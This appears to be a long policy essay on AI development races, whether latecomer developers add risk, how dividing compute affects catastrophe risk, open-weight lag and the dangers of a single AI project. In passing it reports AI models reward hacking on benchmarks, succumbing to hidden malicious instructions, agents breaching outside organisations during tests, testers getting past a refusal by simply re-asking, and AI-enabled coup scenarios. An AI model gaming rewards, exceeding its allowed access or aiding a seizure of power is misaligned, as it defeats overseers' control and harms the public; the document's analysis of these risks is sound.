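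The models of Armstrong, Han and Gan also leave out how a newcomer might help its rivals by doing safety research and finding faults, so they cannot show whether that help would outweigh the extra pressure.

The result depends most on developers having no common rule. In Gan's main version, a lone developer would choose the same pace as three developers under such a rule, because it too would have no rival to beat and would bear the whole loss. In principle, governments could therefore use a common rule to make several developers as cautious as a monopolist.

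The number of developers would still matter under the rule, since each could fail separately, but probably less than whether they were racing. If each of Gan's three developers carried a fixed share of the 6% risk and three more joined at the same slow pace, the total would rise to about 11%, compared with 53% for two developers in an open race. The newcomers would also have to obey the rule, and a developer could still improve its odds of winning the prize by advancing in secret.

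## Whether latecomers take greater risks than leaders

In most of the race models, a newcomer is one more developer of the same kind. Many people fear that a latecomer would behave worse than existing developers. Because it is behind, it may skip tests that a leader has time to run. If so, a latecomer would add more to total risk than an existing developer does, and governments would have a reason to keep it out even if there were only a few developers.

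### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two rival states that race to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. A mistake by either could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, with some chance of moving up a level in every period, and it can deploy the technology at any time. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 3 can deploy without danger. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, but both get −1 if there is a disaster. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, e stands for enmity. Here it is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

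Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits, but can make one attempt to deploy. The attempt has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and a 60% chance of achieving nothing and still losing. If winning is worth 0, disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is enmity, then waiting is worth −e and the attempt is worth −0.1 − 0.6e. The laggard therefore gambles if enmity is above 0.25. If worse technology cuts its chance of winning to 2% and the chance of disaster stays at 10%, it gambles only if enmity is above 0.83.

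In the full model, too, a laggard cuts corners on safety when it dreads losing and could still win with inferior technology. Stafford and colleagues doubt that the United Kingdom would trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, but they think Russia might.

Most latecomers are closer to the United Kingdom than to Russia in how they would view an American lead, or are too far behind to win by taking risks. South Korea, for example, has no obvious reason to see an American lead as nearly as bad as a disaster, and Malawi would lose even if it skipped every precaution. But Stafford and colleagues point out that enmity also measures how desperate a state is to win. A bridge power whose leaders believe they must choose between dependency and weakness might be more desperate than its friendly relations with Washington suggest.

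Helping a desperate laggard catch up can make the race safer, because once the laggard reaches level 2, it can deploy something as powerful as its old level-1 technology while understanding it much better. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, compared with 1% for an attempt one level below that limit.

Whether a tie is safer than a gap depends on the product of enmity and the chance that a level-1 attempt ends the race, in victory or disaster. If this product is no more than twice the risk of the more cautious kind of attempt, both states wait for the safe version. Above that, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, because the laggard stays out until it catches up. Above a higher threshold, the laggard gambles even while behind, and the gap becomes more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues prove this for certain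 ranges of the other quantities and find similar patterns computationally outside those ranges.

This partly contradicts *Racing to the Precipice*, where closeness is dangerous because capability helps a team win but doesn't make its AI safer at a given level of precaution. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that learns more can achieve the same power with less danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) comes closer to the older result. In its model, states reduce safety drastically when they discover they are close, and compete less when they discover they are far apart.

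I would put more weight on the models' shared point that a state with no real prospect of winning has little reason to gamble. This means the dangerous latecomer is one that is desperate and nearly capable enough to win.

### When the leader is the one who cuts safety

Leaders also take risks in Stafford and colleagues' model, sometimes while the laggard waits. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and deploying a weaker, better-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries a risk between about 17% and 20%, the laggard stays out and the leader deploys the weaker version, so all the immediate danger comes from the leader. The leader hurries because it expects both states to deploy at their limits if the laggard catches up. It would be more willing to wait if it expected restraint at that point.

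A leader may also hurry because it expects the laggard to be reckless. If the leader wins, the race ends before the laggard can cause a disaster. But the leader's own attempt could also cause a disaster, so a laggard's reputation for recklessness can be dangerous even if the laggard never deploys anything.

With three states, a race between one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is fairly low or the laggards' technology is poor. When enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good, a three-way tie is safest. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. To use this result, a government would need to know how desperate each rival is, which is hard to observe from outside.

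### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and matched them in pairs to play a race for money. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, 44% of them from South Africa. Each participant acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

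If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

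Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data did not support them. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Nor did their general appetite for risk, which the researchers gauged with a choice among six gambles, predict their play. With a maximum of 10%, in a group the researchers added later, the figure was 64%, a small to moderate difference. (The caption of one chart gives the opposite direction, but the reported averages support this reading.)

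The rules help explain why a higher maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win. Even with the maximum at 90%, that choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raised a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, and the clearest was imitation. Among participants who had just chosen Safe and were at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

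The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a quarter in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis, which does not account for the players' previous combination of choices when estimating the effect of position, shows no sign that being behind made people less safe. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned, the effects of the rival's last choice and of race position both narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

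### From players to states and companies

The design also limits what we can learn about latecomers from the experiment. Only winners suffered setbacks, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk. In a catastrophe, the losers would die too. Players who had fallen behind therefore had less to lose by gambling than real latecomers would.

All players also started level, with the same options. A player fell behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival, and could often catch up within a few rounds. A latecomer country is behind because it lacks chips, money or experienced engineers, and it cannot close that gap by briefly neglecting safety. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real races involve many actors, uncertain capabilities, regulation and concern for reputation, and that their game covers private losses rather than shared ones.

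We cannot tell from the experiment whether a state or a company would be more or less careful than someone playing for a few pounds. It may be more careful because boards, lawyers and regulators can object, or less careful if the people who gain from speed can silence those who object.

The finding on imitation seems more likely to carry over, because it resembles what people do in other experiments with repeated games. But it gives no particular reason to fear latecomers, since a leader that sees a rival skip precautions can just as easily do the same.

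### How developers compare in practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of developers' conduct. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it also gave Han funding for research on safety in AI races. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, like American university grades. The table also includes scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

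| Developer | Home country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | No |
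| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

The table appears to support the fear that latecomers take greater risks. The three leading developers have the three best scores, and the companies below them generally disclose less about dangerous capabilities and have weaker safety plans. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral had published a full safety framework, a document in which a developer explains which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

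The leaders also scored poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing catastrophes such as loss of control, and that grade was a D+.

The index probably favours the leaders, because a panel can only give credit for precautions it knows about. The average score is 1.83 for the five companies that answered the survey and 0.58 for the four that did not. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including one on whether the company took part in the survey. Not answering may be a bad sign, but it is weaker evidence of carelessness than a failed inspection. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes open-weight models, so it could fairly object to indicators designed for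 closed services, but not to criticism that it has no plan for extreme risks.

Testing models directly avoids some of this bias, because it doesn't require a company's cooperation. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In tests of reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were models from Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world.

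The ranking changed when the testers hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model. Google therefore ranked near the bottom of one comparison and at the top of another, though with different models. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones, which suggests that a developer's release policy may matter at least as much as how late it started. These tests measure only how models behave, which is one part of how careful a company is.

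### The leaders' record in 2026

The experts graded the companies before some of the year's most serious known failures to control AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies are leading developers and among the best funded in the world, but they failed to contain their own systems during testing.

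However, counting such incidents would be a poor way to rank developers. Suppose a leader runs 10,000 risky tests, has an intrusion in one of every 5,000 and reports them all, while a newcomer runs 500 tests, has an intrusion in one of every 1,000 and reports half of them. The public would learn of two intrusions at the leader and, on average, a quarter of an intrusion at the newcomer. The leader would appear eight times worse, even though the newcomer is five times as likely to have an intrusion in any given test.

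Leaders also have more capable agents, and a weaker agent might fail to break into anything even if its developer took no precautions. Disclosure biases the index and the incident record in opposite directions, because it improves a company's grade but lengthens its list of known failures. A fairer test would compare the precautions each developer had in place when its models first reached the same level of capability. Nobody seems to have done this systematically.

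A comparison of catastrophic risk, though, should not simply correct for the leaders' greater capability, because that capability is part of the danger. A careful developer with a very powerful system may pose more risk than a careless developer with a weak one. A latecomer's carelessness matters more as its models catch up.

The leaders have also weakened their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will add safeguards or stop. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, and reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges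 even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that voluntary safety commitments are eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

Anthropic's change is close to what *Racing to the Precipice* would predict, since a leader in that model can be only as careful as its lead allows. The change may also have been more honest than keeping a promise the company no longer expected to honour. But the developer with the best safety grade has now said publicly that its willingness to stop depends on how close its rivals are, so the concern that latecomers will put competition ahead of safety applies to Anthropic too.

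Some evidence does suggest that leaders take more care. Anthropic first released its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations because of what attackers could do with it. OpenAI later said it was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, according to thezvi's AI newsletter, *AI #197*. A company with a comfortable lead can take such steps more easily, and leaders who behave better may also influence other developers. In simulations by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020), changing the behaviour of a few well-connected developers could shift the whole population towards safety.

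### Late, poor or badly regulated

A late developer may take risks because it is behind, because it cannot pay for safety work or because nobody supervises it. Governments can help fund safety work and improve supervision without moving the developer closer to the frontier.

None of these explanations is enough on its own to account for the companies' grades. xAI has far more compute than most developers and still failed. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has stricter AI rules than most places, and came last. The Future of Life Institute thinks that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies, so rules may have helped there. Conduct can also change quickly. In about half a year, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a fuller safety framework by then, while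 the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Nine companies are too few to separate these causes properly. Only Mistral comes from a latecomer country, and one company's behavior is not enough to predict how a Korean company or a multinational project would behave.

The weaker companies could fill some of their gaps at little cost by publishing a safety framework, naming the person who can stop a release and protecting employees who report problems. Testing for dangerous capabilities costs more, and foreign governments could help by lending specialists, paying for outside evaluations or training the local regulator. Developers would then find it harder to claim that they couldn't afford to be cautious, though they would be just as eager to win.

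Help with safety can also raise the risk of disaster. In the example with enmity at 0.3, suppose safety research cuts the risk from deploying at the limit of one's knowledge from 21% to 16%. States that would have held back now deploy at their limits at every stage, and the overall risk rises. A large enough improvement in safety would lower the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues find that small improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the rivals are then more likely to be already deploying their most dangerous systems.

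Giving a laggard extra compute calls for more care than giving it safety assistance, because compute could turn a desperate state with no chance of winning into one that might win by taking large risks. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact that might prevent this, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side gains by keeping it. When the rewards of winning are high, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides falls within a certain range.

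## Whether dividing a fixed amount of compute creates more dangerous developers

Giving a latecomer part of a fixed compute budget makes the latecomer more capable and an existing holder less capable, so total risk could rise or fall. Much depends on how fast danger grows with the size of a holding.

Let r(C) be the chance that a developer holding compute C causes a catastrophe. If n developers divide a pool P equally, and their risks are small and independent, then

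total risk ≈ n × r(P/n)

Division lowers the total if a small holder poses less risk per chip than a large one, and raises it if a small holder poses more. (The formula ignores races. If firms that share a fixed pool hurry more as their number grows, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, then r itself rises with n.)

### How danger grows with compute

Suppose a single developer with all the compute would pose a 1% risk of catastrophe. The table shows how the risk changes when ten developers divide the compute equally, under three invented assumptions about how risk grows with compute.

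| How risk grows | Risk from each of ten holders | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute brings four times the risk | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Twice the compute brings twice the risk | 0.1% | 1% |
| Four times the compute brings twice the risk | 0.3% | about 3% |

In the middle row division makes no difference, as with carbon.

Real dangers probably differ in how sharply they increase with compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes performance thresholds, where a little more compute greatly improves what a model can do. Language models learned three-digit addition in roughly this way, although most such jumps look more like steep but gradual improvements when examined closely. If dangerous skills arrive like that, developers below the threshold pose almost no risk, and a division of compute that keeps everyone below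 it is safe.

Some capabilities also reach a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute now adds almost nothing. If a dangerous capability reached its ceiling with a small share of the total compute, a developer with that share would be as dangerous in that respect as one with far more.

Some dangerous biological tools may take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons. A pool of 10²⁷ operations would cover ten million training runs of that size, so no realistic division would leave anyone with too little compute to train such a tool.

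Losing control of an AI system probably requires more general ability and therefore more compute. Seizing power may require far more compute than anybody else has. Both would favour dividing compute into small shares, but these are guesses, since nobody seems to have measured r for any catastrophe.

### A pool of 10²⁷ operations

An invented example shows how the number of holders and the passage of time interact. Suppose the total compute is 10²⁷ operations and a developer initially needs 10²⁶ to build a dangerous system. Each developer that can build one has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every year, better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third of the previous year's amount for all developers.

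| Equal holders | Operations each | When they can build the system | Risk from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁷ | Now | 1% |
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Now | 4.9% |
| 20 | 5 × 10²⁵ | After about 8 months | 18% |
| 100 | 10²⁵ | After about 25 months | 63% |

Dividing the compute among up to ten holders raises the risk, because each share is still large enough to make its holder a dangerous developer. With ten holders, the risk is 9.6%. An eleventh would make every share too small and reduce the risk to zero, but only for about a month. Dividing the compute further would lengthen the delay but leave a larger number of dangerous developers when it ends.

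The last column assumes the system stays as dangerous as it was at the start. Patches, vaccines and better safety methods could make it less dangerous during the delay if people know what to prepare for.

### Holders who pool, sell or wait

The delay also depends on holders not combining their compute. Two of the twenty could reach 10²⁶ today by pooling their shares. If all twenty paired off, there would be ten dangerous developers and a 9.6% risk, compared with one developer and a 1% risk if a single buyer acquired every share. A sale of compute, unlike a sale of carbon permits, can therefore create or remove a dangerous developer.

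Holders of compute would often want to trade it. If the most valuable capabilities, like the most dangerous ones, appear only above some threshold, half the necessary compute is worth little by itself but a lot to someone with the other half. Equal division would therefore be hardest to maintain when it does the most for safety.

Governments could ban transfers, but the ban would have to cover renting, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute. It would also rule out joint projects like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose for bridge powers. And it would hurt some of the countries the division was supposed to help. Malawi might gain more from selling its share than from using it, because compute is of little use without engineers and reliable electricity.

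A better rule might allow trade but forbid any training run above the compute threshold, whoever owns the chips. It would have to count operations over the whole life of a run, because if the shares in the example were annual allowances, a holder could reach 10²⁶ operations by training for two years.

Distance between chips makes compute harder to pool, though perhaps not for long. The chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them close together. Decentralised training spreads a run across separate sites that exchange results less often. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) lists decentralised training among five developments that could weaken controls on compute. The other four are small, hidden, augmented and open-weight models. The fear is that developers could hide small models more easily if they trained them across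 separate sites.

Splitting a training run across data centres usually wastes some compute. If it wasted a third, three of the twenty holders would have to pool their compute instead of two, which is not much of an obstacle. Inspectors would have a harder job because they would have to notice that three ordinary-looking data centres in three countries were training the same model.

### A line that has to keep falling

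A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. Kembery notes that thresholds are attractive mainly because a regulator can estimate a model's training compute before the model is finished and decide early whether to examine it.

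Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed threshold. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a language model of given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.9 to 4.8 that includes the threefold gain in the invented example. The twenty holders could therefore cross the threshold anywhere from five to thirteen months later, so a government could not know when the division would stop protecting anyone.

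Figures from Epoch AI point to a similar rate. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on Epoch's capabilities index in its version of March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, took about a sixth as much compute and scored 133. If both developers relied only on their own work, algorithms improved by at least 2.8 times a year. (Two models make a rough check, and DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' published methods or models.)

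DeepSeek-V3 was a better model than GPT-4 but fell below the EU's compute threshold, which GPT-4 exceeded. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 in January 2026, was also below the threshold, having been trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A fixed threshold will therefore exclude models more capable than those it once covered. In the EU, a developer whose model is below the threshold largely decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release, unless a scientific panel intervenes. Supporters of thresholds want regulators to adjust them, but Kembery thinks it is unclear what evidence and procedures regulators would use.

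In the example, a regulator who wanted to catch the same capability every year would have to lower the line from 10²⁶ operations to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. The regulator could instead keep the twenty holders below the line by shrinking the pool of compute by two-thirds every year, even as factories make more chips than ever. Neither policy seems to give a latecomer a stable share to plan around.

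Regulators could also overreact, because some capabilities may run into limits that better algorithms cannot remove, and efficiency gains on one task may not carry over to another. Kembery accepts that progress could plateau. But if the best AI systems start doing AI research, they may find ways to build dangerous models with much less compute, and developers with little compute would benefit from the leaders' work.

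### Who reaches a capability first

A fixed pool does not have to be divided equally. Pilz and colleagues have a simple model of what happens when some developers spend much more than others. Write i for a developer's spending on training compute, f_h for the number of operations that money buys and f_a for the performance those operations produce. Then

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Under a limit on operations, only better algorithms (f_a) still help.

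Such progress has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders advance too. By the time a small company can build what the leader built two years ago, the leader has something better.

The leader therefore tends to discover each dangerous capability first. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* uses the term "critical period" for the time before others can reproduce it. The leader can use this time to test the system, warn governments and build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The lead is less useful in biology, where even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker model helped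 design.

Equal division removes this period. In the invented example, all twenty holders cross the line at the same time, so nobody has seen the danger in advance or has a stronger model for defense.

Suppose instead that one developer gets half of the same pool and twenty others split the rest equally, with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations each. The large developer can build the dangerous system immediately, so there is a 1% risk from the start. But the others need about 15 months before they can build it, compared with 8 months when twenty developers share the whole pool equally. The unequal split therefore creates some danger now but gives a longer warning. This trade is worthwhile only if the large developer shares what it learns and doesn't use its lead against everybody else.

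In the existing market, where total compute isn't fixed, leading developers have been able to stay ahead by increasing their spending faster than smaller developers and by becoming more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. A fixed pool would stop leaders from buying a bigger advantage, but they could still keep their methods secret, so developers with equal shares of compute might still have very unequal systems.

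### How long exclusion keeps a capability scarce

People who cannot train a dangerous model may be able to download one. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long limiting access to compute can keep people from getting a dangerous model.

Epoch AI finds that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up once the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and leading companies do not release all their best models.

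For cyber skills alone, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025.

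The lag may not keep shrinking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results do not predict when open models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

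Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier across a wider set of skills. A range of four to eight months fits most of this evidence, though the lag on unfamiliar, real-world tasks could be longer.

Exclusion therefore seems to delay anyone who only needs to use a model by months rather than years, much as Kapoor and Narayanan argue. AISI describes those months as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. It also found that the open models' safeguards hardly hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

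The lag also depends on who publishes model weights, not just on who has compute. Most of the leading open-weight models come from companies like Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which already have enough compute to train them. Denying chips to South Korea would lengthen the lag only if a Korean company would otherwise have published a better model than the Chinese companies do. And if any frontier developer released its best model openly, the lag would drop to zero however strictly governments controlled chips.

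Today's figures are also a poor guide to a world with a compute budget. Followers now learn from the leaders and buy more compute every year, but a fixed pool would prevent them from buying more. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would need about 25 months to match what the leader can build today. A budget could therefore keep followers excluded for longer, provided they could not copy the leader's work.

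### Using a copied model and building the next one

Copying helps a developer catch up with the leaders more than it helps it overtake them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on text generated by the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could put them ahead, and the leaders probably have the advantage in doing so, because testing ideas takes compute. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

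Developers can copy each other's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several developers followed within months, some with several times less compute. But a follower that learned all the leader's methods on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and by then the leader would be working on another one. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish.

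Training on another model's output, often called distillation, helps followers more. Epoch AI thinks it might reduce the compute needed severalfold, though the evidence is patchy. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

Small distilled copies of a model perform much worse than the original. DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a test based on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. Leaders can also keep their best models private, which leaves followers less to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute but probably does not close it.

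Some dangers don't require a new model. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker could do the same with a downloaded copy of the model and rented chips, so dividing frontier compute differently would hardly affect this threat. How compute is divided would matter, though, if the attacker wanted to run thousands of copies at once.

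Developers can also improve a copied model rather than just use it or build a successor from scratch. They first train a base model on huge amounts of data and then improve it with further training, known as post-training. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If that is right, a latecomer with a modest share of compute could download a strong base model and make it considerably more capable without repeating the initial training, which takes the most compute.

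A compute budget could easily miss this. Anyone who downloads Kimi K2.5 gets the result of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that someone else ran. If the budget counts only the compute a country uses itself, two countries with equal shares can end up with very different systems, depending on the models they start from. Regulators would need to add the compute used to train the base model to the compute used to improve it, and even that total would not measure what the developer had learned through distillation.

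Withholding frontier compute from South Korea or France would do little to stop a terrorist who can wait a few months for an open model. It could do much more to keep a new contender from competing at the frontier, because a tenfold gap in compute still seems hard to overcome, even with copying.

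## Whether concentrated development brings catastrophic risks of its own

A single project has nobody to race and only one set of weights to guard, but it also has no rival that could expose or stop it. An irreversible seizure of power is a catastrophe, as an AI takeover is, so if a monopoly makes such a seizure easier, having fewer developers does not necessarily reduce the total risk.

### What merging the projects would change

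In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the main effects of centralising AI development. They use "centralising" to mean that only one Western project, in practice an American one, would do the initial training of frontier models. Governments could do this by merging the companies or closing all but the leading one.

Merging would probably reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could also restrain companies that stay separate, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

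Pooling American compute could either ease or intensify the race with China. It might lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause later. But China might pool its own compute in response, and a large government project might be slow. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging AI projects would concentrate power, though they are unsure how much. Merging would eliminate rivals with the skill to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would no longer need to sell its best models to keep customers, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also probably work more closely with the US government, since a president has time to deal closely with one project but not six.

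A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson cannot say whether it would be more secure overall. They think merging projects is more likely to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a commenter argues the opposite view with invented figures. An attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project, or a 33% chance against each of three, because it must divide its effort. The chance that at least one of the three loses its weights is then 70%. To bring that down to 50%, each project would need to cut its risk to about 21%. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could provide or require security that good.

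Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad, because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

### How much depends on the risk of losing control

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people who study it would put it, and they acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely could accept most of their analysis and still want a single project. A would-be dictator needs an AI that obeys, so the less likely AI is to obey, the less the possibility of dictatorship adds to the total risk.

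Suppose merging cuts the risk of losing control by a fifth but doubles the risk that somebody seizes power with AI that remains under control, from 3% to 6%. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, merging raises the total risk from 12.7% to 13.5%. If it starts at 50%, merging lowers the total from 51.5% to 43.6%. Merging leaves the total unchanged when the risk of losing control starts at about 14%, not far above the figure Hadshar and Davidson give.

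But their conclusion also depends on a belief that this reply doesn't address. They doubt that merging would significantly reduce the risk of losing control, because China would speed up and regulators could restrain several Western companies. If merging left that risk unchanged, it would be a bad idea whether the risk was 10% or 50%. Supporters of a single project therefore have to show both that AI is dangerous and that the project would slow down.

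### How a small group could seize power

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone is not enough to show that catastrophe would follow, and that wider diffusion is not automatically safe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail.

According to *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), people who want to seize a country have always needed help from many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed within days partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, human refusal would no longer stop a coup.

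The simplest way for a head of state to seize power with AI is to replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that openly obey him personally. He could do this gradually, perhaps a few departments at a time, and justify it as a way to save money. If he then ignored an election result, the people who might have refused his orders would no longer hold the jobs needed to carry them out.

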